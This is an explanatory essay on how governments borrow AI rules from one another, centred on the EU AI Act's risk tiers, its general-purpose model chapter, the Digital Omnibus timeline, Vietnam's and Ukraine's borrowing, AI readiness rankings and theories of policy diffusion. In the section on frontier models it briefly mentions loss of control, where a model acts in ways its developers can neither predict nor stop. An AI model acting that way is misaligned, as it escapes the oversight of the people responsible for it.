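# How governments copy each other's AI rules, and what copying does to safety standards

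## What are AI rules, and what does it mean to borrow them?

On 10 December 2025 Vietnam's National Assembly passed the country's first stand-alone law on artificial intelligence. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's guide *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law foundation and outlook* (2026), many of the law's terms resemble those of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, but it also differs from the Act in many places and leaves some points for the government to clarify.

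AI rules are the laws, regulations and official guidelines that govern how companies and public bodies may build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most are only a few years old. *Brave new world* (AFP, in The Star, 2026) treats the EU as the first mover and roughly divides the frameworks of many other countries, from Brazil to the United Arab Emirates, into risk-based rules like the EU's and guidelines that favour innovation.

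Legislators rarely write such rules from scratch. Lawyers call a rule or a whole law taken from another legal system a *legal transplant*. Political scientists use a wider term, *policy diffusion*, for when one government's choice of policy changes how likely others are to adopt it. The text a government borrows from is its *template*. This is usually a law in force elsewhere, but it can also be a *model law*, a non-binding text that its drafters offer to several parliaments to adopt or adapt. The effect on safety depends mostly on what happens to the template's *safety provisions*, which are the legal duties meant to prevent or limit harm from AI, such as testing, incident reporting, audits or a ban on a use.

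### Wording, structure and vocabulary

Copied wording is the easiest kind of borrowing to spot. The EU Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A drafter in another country can easily copy that phrase, but may have taken it from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, instead of the EU. The OECD revised its own definition in 2023, and the EU's legislators closely followed it. Two laws with the same definition may therefore share a source, rather than one having copied the other.

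Copied text can also have a different effect if the drafter leaves out a related paragraph. The EU Act bans police from using live biometric identification, chiefly facial recognition, in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding abducted people or preventing a terrorist attack. A separate paragraph requires police to get permission from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must request it within 24 hours. If a parliament copied the ban and its exceptions word for word but left out this requirement, its text would allow police to use the technology for the excepted purposes without anyone else's permission.

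A government copies structure when it adopts the framework of another government's law but writes much of the text itself. The framework might be a new agency, or a set of risk levels with heavier duties at each step, as in a *risk-tier law*. Vietnam's law copies structure in this way. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* presents it as a clear case of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad, because its risk classification and concepts are so similar to the EU's. Governments that copy structure can add to the original as well as cut from it. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* describes a Brazilian bill that takes its framework from the EU Act and seeks to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights.

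A government can also borrow vocabulary without the duties. A law can define "high-risk system" and "human oversight" but attach no test, record or penalty to either. Such a law resembles its template but gives companies nothing new to do. MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam’s AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* concludes that Vietnam "selectively borrowed the structure and terminology" of the EU Act. The extent to which Vietnam also borrowed the duties depends partly on clarifications the government still had to issue when the law passed.

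Similarity between two governments' rules does not prove that one borrowed from the other. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of governments' public lists of their own AI systems, warns that similar instruments may result from diffusion, but may equally come from similar administrative problems, norms already in wide circulation, or a limited vocabulary for describing AI. The same applies to statutes, since two countries may both regulate hiring software simply because it is used in both. Drafting papers and dates are better evidence of borrowing, as are odd details that two drafters would be unlikely to choose independently, such as a particular number or an unusual exception.

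### The EU AI Act as a template

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of what people use them for. At the top are practices that it bans outright. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview by the EU's executive, counts nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime (where the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits)
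- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions in workplaces and schools
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce traits such as race or political opinion
- live biometric identification by police in public places
- generating intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended legal text with every change marked. The text has ten lettered bans because it treats the two halves of the last item separately. A researcher who compares laws by counting bans first has to decide whether to count such an item as one ban or two.

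High-risk systems are the tier below banned ones. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs outside safety checks under EU law, or a safety component of one, such as software in surgical robots. It can also be high-risk because it serves one of the uses listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which cover eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) must set up risk management, control data quality, keep logs, arrange human oversight and register the system in an EU database.

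Transparency duties apply to a further group. Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with a machine, and those who publish deepfakes must label them. The Act places no obligations on the remaining systems. When preparing its proposal, the European Commission estimated that these would make up 85% of AI systems, a figure it repeats in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

General-purpose AI models fit badly into a scheme organised by use because they can do many tasks and go into many products. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the European Parliament added one during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A foreign drafter who borrowed from the 2021 text would therefore have found the risk tiers but nothing about these models.

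As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A stricter regime covers models with "systemic risk". These are models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the routes into this class:

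1. An evaluation with suitable technical tools and benchmarks finds high-impact capabilities.
2. The training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure above. This *compute threshold* creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities.
3. The Commission designates the model as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

What the definition covers changes as the most advanced models change, but the number stays the same until the Commission amends it. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which avoids going through the full legislative process again.

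*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion. They can rely on a code of practice to show compliance until formal technical standards exist.

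The Act applies in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved several dates, chiefly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament approved the changes in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The dates below follow the amended law and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

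| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff training in AI, and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; EU and national supervisory bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement begins, including for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
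| 2 August 2027 | Duties reach general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025; each member state should have a supervised test environment |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

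In December 2026, the Act's outright bans apply in the EU, but its other rules on hiring, credit and policing do not yet bind anyone there. Vietnam's law took effect on 1 March 2026 and gives most existing providers and users of AI systems until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. A country that borrows the EU's rules can therefore reach its deadlines before the EU reaches the matching ones, with no European experience of the high-risk duties to learn from.

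Governments also use two other types of law as templates. A frontier-developer law, such as California's SB 53, puts duties on the few companies that train the most capable models, regardless of how customers use those models. A promotional framework law mainly organises state support for the industry and imposes few binding duties. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* also found this emphasis on innovation in recent South Korean and Japanese legislation.

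### Rules on uses and rules on frontier models

Rules on hiring software protect applicants from unfair rejection, rules on credit scoring protect borrowers, and rules on policing protect suspects. The harm falls on a particular person, often through an official or a company that a court can hold to account. Whether such rules apply depends on what a system is meant to do. Nearly every entry in Annex III of the EU AI Act begins with systems "intended to be used" for some task, and the Act defines that purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

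A *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, can do harm that its provider never intended and that no list of uses covers. It might help a user attack computer networks or make a weapon. It might also act in ways that its developers can neither predict nor stop, which is known as loss of control. EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* reproduces a Commission text that lists loss of control among the systemic risks that providers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate. These risks call for different safeguards from those that protect a job applicant, who needs an accurate system, a human reviewer and a right to complain. To protect against a dangerous capability, someone must test the model for it, secure the model against theft and tell the authorities when something goes wrong.

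A small program that a bank trains to decide who gets a loan falls under Annex III of the EU AI Act, however little computation its training took. If a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and offers it for no purpose listed in that annex, the high-risk rules don't apply, but the chapter on general-purpose models does. A country that copied only the risk tiers would regulate the bank but not the company, and a country that copied only a frontier-developer law would do the reverse.

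The two sets of rules overlap somewhat. The ban on harmful manipulation applies to a system of any size, the rules on critical infrastructure guard against some large accidents, and both sets apply when a bank builds its loan program on a frontier model. A country may also have a practical reason to copy only the tiers. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) noted that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk, and a country without any such company may expect its own supervisors to have little to supervise. But models cross borders easily, so the chapter it left out matters if people there use frontier models and the country cannot count on another state's supervision to protect them.

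### Standards on paper, in practice and in results

"Safety standard" can mean a duty in a statute, a duty that an authority enforces, or a reduction in harm. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

The EU adopted its rules for high-risk AI in 2024, but they won't apply to hiring and credit until December 2027. Most of the detail that engineers would need is still missing. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, which is a technical specification, are legally presumed to comply with the rules it covers. According to the European Parliament's research service, Europe's standards bodies had published one such standard under the AI Act by October 2026, on quality management. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026.

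Lawyers differ on the 2026 changes to the EU AI Act. White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), welcomes the certainty of fixed dates but advises businesses that the extra time does not materially reduce the work ahead. Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes more cosmetic than real because, in her view, the EU only gave itself more time. On either reading, the changes left the Act's written requirements much the same and postponed the deadlines for meeting them.

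Harm is even harder to observe. A duty to report incidents usually raises the number recorded at first, even if the real number is falling. Companies may also change their behaviour before a rule applies, or ignore it for years once it does. A study that counts countries with risk tiers therefore measures only how widely the wording has spread. To learn whether anyone is safer, a researcher needs evidence of tests carried out, systems withdrawn, penalties imposed or injuries avoided.

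### Three claims about copying

One claim is that copying spreads safety provisions. Its supporters would need to show that the borrower's law contains a duty missing from its earlier drafts, that the drafting record or the wording links this duty to the template, and that companies have acted because of it. The claim would be weaker if countries that never looked at the template adopted the same duty at about the same time, or if borrowers copied the template's wording without its duties.

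A more pessimistic claim is that copying spreads gaps. The EU Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This is partly for a constitutional reason: national security remains a matter for the member states, and the Act has to leave their powers intact. A national parliament faces no such limit, so if it copies the exclusion without debate, it adopts a gap whose original reason does not apply at home. But defence ministries everywhere have their own reasons to want an exemption, so the drafting record matters here too in judging whether copying was the cause. If a borrower creates a gap by leaving out a chapter, the template is not to blame. Borrowers that notice and fill a template's gaps would be evidence against the claim.

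The remaining claim is that copying causes *lock-in*, the persistence of a rule after the reasons for its original form have changed. The worry is that weak or dated rules will stay in place for the most capable models. Two parts of the EU's law can help test this. In 2026 the EU added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and a country that copied the 2024 text will lack them unless it amends its law or already has an equivalent elsewhere. Similarly, a country that copies the compute threshold of 10^25 but gives no authority the power to change it will have no ready way to update the figure as it becomes dated. Evidence against lock-in would include borrowers that amend their laws as the template changes or build in their own reviews, and home-grown laws that age just as badly. The comparison also has to include countries with no AI law, because a dated rule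 may still protect people better than none.

All three claims can be true of different provisions in the same law. A country might gain a useful ban on social scoring, inherit an exemption it never needed, and keep a compute threshold long after it has stopped distinguishing the most capable models from the rest.

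## How and why do governments compare their AI rules with other states'?

Few members of parliament have time to read foreign statutes, so they ask their research staff for a summary. The Research Service of Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, wrote a 23-page summary of AI legislation around the world for the parliament, *Парламентське дослідження щодо законодавчої регламентації використання технологій штучного інтелекту в державах світу* (2026). The parliament has not yet passed an AI law of its own.

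### The Ukrainian parliament's survey

The survey covers the EU AI Act and nine member states that have passed or drafted laws to carry it out or add to it. It also covers five countries outside the EU with national AI laws (Japan, South Korea, Vietnam, Peru and El Salvador), Colorado and California, and more than a dozen countries with bills, mostly in Latin America. It leaves out China, the United Kingdom and Kazakhstan.

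For most countries, the researchers note some of the law's purpose, whom it covers, its risk levels, its bans, the supervising body, the penalties and any support for industry. The features they note vary, so a reader can't compare the countries point by point. The entry on Brazil gives the maximum fine in the bill (50 million reais, or 2% of a company's yearly turnover), and the entry on Japan notes that the law has no penalties. For Guatemala and Panama, the researchers report little more than that the debate continues. No entry reports an inspection, a fine that a company has had to pay, or a fall in harm. Most of these countries had nothing to report yet, because the law was new or still a bill.

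The researchers describe the EU Act's four levels of risk but do not mention its chapter on general-purpose models. From California they include AB 853, a law on labelling AI-generated content, but not SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers. A Ukrainian drafter who relied only on this survey could copy everything in it and still have no rule for the most capable models.

The survey also contains mistakes that a drafter could repeat. It presents Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as a pending bill, although the bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. It also mistranslates the title of South Korea's law into Ukrainian, so that a law about building a foundation for trust in AI appears to create a trust fund. Some of these mistakes probably come from relying on secondary sources. Six footnotes cite the website of Nemko, a testing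 and certification company that offers AI compliance services, and others cite law firms and sellers of identity checks. Such companies have a commercial reason to report new duties quickly, but less reason to find out whether anyone enforces them.

The researchers conclude by recommending the EU Act as the reference point for a Ukrainian bill, with room for national features. They cite Ukraine's candidacy for EU membership as the reason and offer no evidence that the Act works. They also describe a design from Vietnam that bears on lock-in. Legislators there kept a fixed list of high-risk systems out of the law and let the prime minister update the list, so that the law would not become outdated as quickly.

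### Trackers, assessments and advisers

Other parliaments do similar work. In 2024 the legislative advisers of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies published a report on how to regulate AI that drew on foreign cases, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025). This online tracker, run by the world organisation of national parliaments, covered 67 countries by April 2026, with information from the parliaments themselves on bills, inquiries, hearings and working groups. It lists Morocco, Peru and Türkiye as countries where the EU Act influenced legislation, but doesn't explain how its compilers established this. Its entry for Canada, updated in April 2026, still describes a committee discussing the lapsed bill.

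In many countries the sponsor of a bill attaches an explanatory note, which may cite foreign laws. These notes are useful evidence of what the drafters looked at. But sponsors write them to win support, so they have reason to pick foreign examples that suit the bill.

International organisations compare governments more systematically. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* scores central governments on matters such as AI strategies, oversight and ethics bodies, the openness of their algorithms and their use of AI. The scores come from a survey that the governments fill in, and do not cover Germany or the United States.

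UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has a method for assessing whether a country is ready for AI. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advances Human-Centered AI With New Law, Governance Program, and UNESCO Assessment* reports that Kazakhstan's foreign ministry started such an assessment with UNESCO's regional office. A team from ministries, universities, companies and civil society is to examine the country's laws, economy, schools, research and technology, and practical recommendations will follow. The project began at about the time the country's AI law took effect, on 18 January 2026, so the recommendations can shape amendments and lower-level rules but not the law's original text.

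Governments also bring companies and outside experts into the groups that draft bills, as Kazakhstan did. An adviser who has worked on one country's bill can easily bring its definitions to the next. Some advisers also publish rankings. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks governments on their readiness for AI and helps many of them with their AI work.

### What AI rankings count

The first major AI index came out of Stanford University in 2017, according to the Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025), and several others have followed. In the 2025 edition of Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) ask how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". They score 195 countries on 69 indicators grouped under six headings: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development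 and diffusion, and resilience.

A government can earn a good part of its score with documents. In the 2024 edition of the index, the score for a government's "vision" for AI drew on two databases of national AI policies, one of them run by the OECD, according to *Data Critique*. The Tashkent Times reported that this edition singled out Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Uzbekistan and Zambia for formalizing their visions. The 2025 definition of policy capacity also covers money and international cooperation, but a government can get a top score there and still have a middling result overall. Egypt, Britain, Serbia and Australia all scored 100 for policy capacity, but Egypt scored only 57.5 in total and ranked 51st, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*.

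A country can rank high without a binding AI law. Iida and colleagues accept that some governments will pursue the same goals through voluntary programmes, and the United States ranks first without a general federal AI law. Their definition of governance covers clear principles, the state's own practices and an environment that helps companies comply. Their definition of resilience covers preparation for new risks to safety and security. None of the six definitions mentions inspections or penalties, so the index is weak evidence of whether anyone applies a country's AI rules.

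Other researchers have tried to measure governance more directly. The *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) compares 40 countries on 43 indicators of AI governance. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) covers only eight jurisdictions, but it scores policy separately from the size of a country's economy, computing capacity and AI workforce. In a readiness index, by contrast, a rich country can offset weak rules with data centres.

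Officials pay attention to these tables. Kazakhstan's AI ministry publicised the country's rise from 76th to 60th in the 2025 edition of the Oxford Insights index, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia’s Leader in AI Readiness*. Uzbekistan's AI strategy of October 2024 sets the goal of entering the index's top 50 by 2030. But a change of rank is hard to interpret. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, Oxford Insights changed its central question and increased the number of indicators from 40 to 69 and the number of headings from three to six. Egypt climbed 14 places that year with 1.9 more points, and China rose from 23rd to 8th. Some of this movement may reflect the new method more than anything the governments did.

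### How the Doing Business ranking changed regulation

AI rankings are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on law, so the better evidence comes from an older ranking. From 2006 the World Bank ranked nearly all countries each year by how easy it was to do business there, and gave countries credit for almost any rule change that saved companies time or money. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, studied how governments responded.

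They first looked at English-language news stories from 2016 and found senior officials of 26 countries talking about the ranking. In half of these countries, an official had publicly committed to a particular rank. Indonesia's president wanted the country to rise from 109th to 40th. Russia's president had set a goal of rising from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018.

Officials also reorganised their work around the ranking, and more than 50 governments had committees that used its indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in other countries, and they rose 11 places while the others fell 13. They also gained about twice as many places from each reform, which suggests that they picked reforms for their effect on the rank. The two groups started with similar incomes, growth, types of government and ranks, but the governments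 that set up committees may simply have been keener on reform.

To test whether publishing the ranking had an effect in itself, Doshi and colleagues compared the rules for starting a business before and after 2006 in 134 countries. They adjusted for the existing trend towards lighter rules, as well as for each country's economy, political system and World Bank loans. Two of their four measures still showed an additional drop in 2006, of about 2% in the number of procedures and about 5% in the cost. They call these effects modest, and both estimates narrowly miss the usual 5% level of statistical significance. However, the World Bank had introduced its ratings gradually from 2002, which would make any sudden change in 2006 harder to detect.

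The last test was an experiment with 150 investment professionals in the United States. All of them read the same four facts about the economy of an unnamed country. One group also read that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another read that it ranked 130th, and a control group saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, the first group was 1.1 points more willing to recommend investing than the second, but not significantly more willing than the control group. The gap therefore came mainly from the bad rank putting investors off. Investors have far more information than this in practice, so the experiment shows only that a politician's fear of a poor rank is reasonable.

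These results are fairly good evidence that a ranking can change regulation, especially where officials organise around it, but they don't show that the regulation improved. Doshi and colleagues take no position on whether it did, and compare the reforms with teaching to the test. They also cite research that found little relation between the formal rules in the index and what companies experienced. Firms in some low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked ones. The World Bank dropped the ranking in 2021 after finding irregularities in its data.

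The Oxford Insights index lacks the simplicity that helped make this ranking powerful. It doesn't push every government in one direction, since governments can earn points for both supporting industry and adopting safeguards. If governments respond to AI indexes in the same way, they will tend to produce whatever the indexes count, which for now is more likely to be strategies and oversight bodies than tests of dangerous systems.

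### Four mechanisms of diffusion

Political scientists commonly give four reasons why one government's choice affects another's: learning, competition, emulation and coercion. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) set these out in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* to explain why so many countries had privatised companies, opened their financial markets and become democracies within a few decades. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tested the list on smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence for all four.

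A government learns when it adopts a rule because the rule worked elsewhere, or avoids one because it failed. We would see evidence of learning if adoptions followed good results and stopped after bad ones, or if drafting papers discussed the outcomes of other states' rules as well as their texts. Learning is the most promising of the four for safety, since it should spread effective rules and weed out useless ones.

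Governments don't have much evidence yet about how well AI laws work, though. The EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet, and the laws of Kazakhstan, South Korea and Vietnam all took effect in 2026. Even a longer record might not show whether a law works. If a law is meant to prevent a disaster that would otherwise happen once in 20 years, five years without a disaster are weak evidence that it works, because they would be likely even without the law. By the time researchers have measured a law's effects, companies may also be selling quite different systems.

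A law's burdens become visible much sooner than its benefits. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 and then postponed it from February to June 2026 because of worries about its effect on consumers and businesses, as the Ukrainian survey notes. The EU also postponed its high-risk rules. Foreign drafters could learn from both decisions that such rules are hard to prepare for, but not whether they prevent harm. A government that learns only from this early evidence may therefore decide to require less.

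When competition drives the comparison, a government looks at the countries it competes with for investment, companies or skilled workers, and changes its rules to avoid losing that business or talent. A researcher would expect it to react soon after a rival's move, and to react more to a rival than to a neighbour with a different economy. Whether this lowers safety standards depends on what the companies want. They may want light rules, but they may also want legal certainty or access to a large market that demands strict rules.

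In emulation, a government copies states that it respects or resembles and pays little attention to how their policies have performed. Policies would then spread along ties of language, region or prestige even where results are poor or unknown, and drafters would copy features that serve no purpose at home. Emulation is probably the least reliable mechanism for safety. If a government is rewarded just for having a law, it has little reason to pay for inspectors, and it can copy the gaps in a template as easily as the duties.

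In Shipan and Volden's data, imitation of larger cities did not last as long as the other three processes, and larger cities were better at learning from others. If countries behave like cities, which is far from certain, imitation should be most common where ministries have few people to study foreign results.

In coercion, a stronger party changes a weaker one's incentives. Simmons and colleagues define it broadly enough to include military threats, loan conditions, and a monopoly on information or expertise, so it could cover a government that depends on a single foreign adviser. The clearest evidence would be a law that a country adopts when the stronger party sets a condition, and that similar countries without the condition don't adopt.

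Ukraine's interest in the EU Act partly fits this description, since a country has to adopt EU law in order to join. But theories of coercion mostly assume that the weaker country would rather refuse, and Ukraine applied for membership. Simmons and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with the International Monetary Fund, whose borrowers sometimes want it to impose conditions on them. For safety, such pressure has one advantage over emulation, because a candidate for membership must eventually adopt all EU law, including chapters that a country copying by choice might leave out. However, the duties may not be enforced if the stronger party checks only the text of the law.

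One decision can have several of these causes. Officials told journalists that a higher place in the Doing Business ranking would bring investment, which is a competitive motive, but some also seemed to want the status for its own sake. In 2006, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia declared that by 2007 no Middle Eastern country should have a better investment climate than his.

### Telling copying from coincidence

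Three Asian countries' AI laws took effect within six weeks in 2026: Kazakhstan's on 18 January, South Korea's on 22 January and Vietnam's on 1 March. The dates alone can't show whether these countries imitated one another, because all three governments had watched the same technology spread since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and all three could read the same EU Act. Laws can also look alike because a consultant or an international organisation gave two neighbours the same advice, even if neither government has read the other's law. Anthropologists call the difficulty of telling imitation from other causes of similarity Galton's problem, after the statistician Francis Galton, who asked in the 19th century whether similar customs in different societies had arisen separately or had a common origin.

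Simmons and colleagues start by assuming that each government decides on its own, then look for evidence against this. Privatisation, financial openness and democracy had all spread along an S-shaped curve, with a few hesitant early adopters, then a rush, then a levelling off. Innovations that spread by example usually follow this curve, but it doesn't prove that governments copied each other, because governments reacting to one shared shock at different speeds can produce the same pattern.

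Adoption studies therefore try to estimate the separate influences. A typical model takes every country *i* in every year *t* and asks how likely it is to adopt the policy:

chance of adoption(*i*, *t*) depends on: *a* × home conditions(*i*, *t*) + year effect(*t*) + *c* × Σ *w*(*i*, *j*) × adopted(*j*, *t* − 1)

Home conditions include income, type of government and the size of the AI industry. The year effect accounts for events that affect all countries at once, such as the arrival of a new technology. The last term adds up the other countries *j* that had adopted the policy by the year before, each weighted by *w*, which measures how closely country *i* is tied to it. If *c* is clearly above zero with the other terms included, other countries' choices seem to matter.

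Researchers distinguish the mechanisms by how they weight other countries. To test for competition, they give most weight to countries that export the same goods or seek the same investors. For emulation, they give most weight to countries with the same language, region or alliances, and for coercion, to the lenders or blocs that a country depends on. A test for learning also needs a measure of how well the policy worked in each country that adopted it.

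Even with good data, the model's year effect removes only shocks that affect every country about equally. If one adviser works across Central Asia, similar rules that result from the advice may look like imitation among neighbours.

A more basic obstacle is that few countries have AI laws. *The International Diffusion of Competition Laws*, which tests the same four mechanisms, could use adoptions from 1955 to 2009. The Ukrainian survey lists five countries outside the EU with national AI laws, and Kazakhstan is a sixth. The 27 EU members can't be counted as separate decisions, because one regulation binds them all. These are too few cases for any statistical model to distinguish four mechanisms reliably.

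*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* is the closest recent test. It checks which of 23 fields each register includes, such as a system's purpose, legal basis or risks, and compares the registers in 120 pairs. On average, the two registers in a pair shared 53% of the fields that at least one of them had.

If governments copy whatever is current, registers that started at about the same time should be more alike. Pairs that started within two years of each other scored 0.540 for similarity, and the remaining pairs scored 0.504. Randomly shuffling the starting years among the registers produced a gap at least that large about 18% of the time, so chance could explain the difference. The registers also did not group clearly by region. Chile's and Colombia's were the most alike, but the next closest match was between Mexico's register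 and a European collection.

This is weak evidence against copying. There are few registers, and the test would miss a government that borrowed from a register several years old, because it would class the two registers as far apart in time. For AI laws, interviews with drafters and close comparison of wording may be more informative, and researchers have begun comparing bills in American states this way.

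The register study also shows that every register gives a system's name and the organisation responsible for it. Only the Dutch and American registers cover risks, and only the American one covers how a person can appeal against a decision.

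## Has the EU AI Act become the world's model?

When the EU's governments approved the AI Act in 2024, they said it could "set a global standard" for regulating AI. By December 2026, a handful of countries had chosen to borrow from it and a few more were legally bound to adopt it. In the largest study of what companies disclose about AI, about 7% of the companies cite the Act.

*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) connects the announcement with a theory by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Bradford argues that the EU can change products abroad without persuading anyone. A company that wants European customers has to follow EU rules, and if making one version of a product costs less than making two, the company sells the European version everywhere. This is the de facto Brussels effect. Governments may also pass similar laws, which is called the de jure effect, because they trust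 the EU's expertise or because companies that already follow EU rules lobby for their competitors at home to face the same ones.

The best-known digital example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2016. According to Crum, Apple and Google came to apply its standards worldwide, and legislators in California and Brazil drew on it. But a country whose privacy law satisfied the EU could receive Europeans' personal data freely, and the AI Act offers governments no comparable reward for copying it.

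### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford expects a Brussels effect only if the market is large, the regulator is capable and the rules are strict. The companies or products must also be unable to move out of the regulator's reach, and making different versions for different markets must cost more than following the strict rules everywhere.

AI meets the first condition fairly well. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, and few companies want to give up such a market. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), a US think tank article critical of the Act, describes American firms as the leading suppliers of AI models and AI systems to the EU. At least one company has left, though. FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, but AI Is Everywhere* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence, whose AI answers doctors' medical questions, withdrew from the EU and the UK, citing regulatory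 risk. The Act doesn't apply in the UK, so it can't have been the only reason.

The EU's capacity is more mixed. It has decades of experience with product safety law, on which it modelled much of the Act, and it can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover for the worst breaches. But it had to postpone the high-risk rules, and Crum points out that a fine comes only after a long process in which the company can respond and fix the problem.

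EU rules can change what companies do elsewhere only if they are stricter than other countries' rules on at least some points. The Act is strict about banned practices, high-risk systems and the most capable models, but it places no obligations on most AI systems. Even a strict ban may change nothing abroad, because a company can stop selling emotion-recognition software to employers in the EU and keep selling it to employers elsewhere.

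Moving out of the EU doesn't help a company much, because the Act applies to providers anywhere if people in the EU use their systems, or even just the output. A company can still leave the EU market or argue that its system belongs in a lighter category. For a use listed in Annex III, the provider can conclude, under conditions set by the Act, that its system poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk rules. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) add in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that if compliance makes a product more expensive or worse, and Europeans then buy much less of it, companies have less reason to stay in the EU market.

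The last condition is the most in doubt. Siegmann and Anderljung expect splitting a product into separate versions for different markets to be expensive when the developer has to change something basic early on and then maintain both versions. Crum thinks most AI products are easy to split. Customers can swap one model for another, whereas they stay on a social network because their friends use it. Software makers already offer different phone apps in different countries, and carmakers and hospital suppliers already adapt the AI in their products to each market.

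Both can be right, because a frontier model is separate from the products built on it. Training such a model costs so much that few developers would train a second one for Europe. They can instead release the same model later in the EU, switch off some of its functions there, filter it differently or withhold it. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-processing Llama models from the EU, saying that the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, notes that American companies made Europe-only versions of their services under earlier EU digital laws.

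How much an EU rule improves safety elsewhere depends on whether it affects the model itself or only a particular product or customer. If EU rules lead a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or protect it better against theft, users elsewhere also benefit because they use the same model. They benefit less if the developer releases the model in their country before testing it. Labels, complaint procedures and human review apply to a particular product or customer, so a company can easily limit them to Europe.

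### What companies disclose

The most quoted evidence of a de facto effect is the Thomson Reuters Foundation's July 2026 analysis of 2,973 companies, which Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. Of the companies that cite the Act in their disclosures, 47% are headquartered outside the EU.

That 47% is a share of a small group. Only 13% of the companies have a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cite the Act. That is about 205 companies, or 7% of the total, of which roughly 95 are outside the EU. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a longer report on the same dataset, also gives 28.7% as the share of companies with a framework, which would more than double the count. But its sector results are consistent only with a share close to 13%.

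The 47% also looks less impressive because at least 77% of the companies in the sample are based outside the EU. If they cited the Act as often as EU companies do, they would make up at least 77% of those citing it. Instead, the figures imply that at least 16% of EU companies cite the Act, compared with at most about 4% of the others. American companies are the largest foreign group, at 35% of the foreign total, or about 34 companies.

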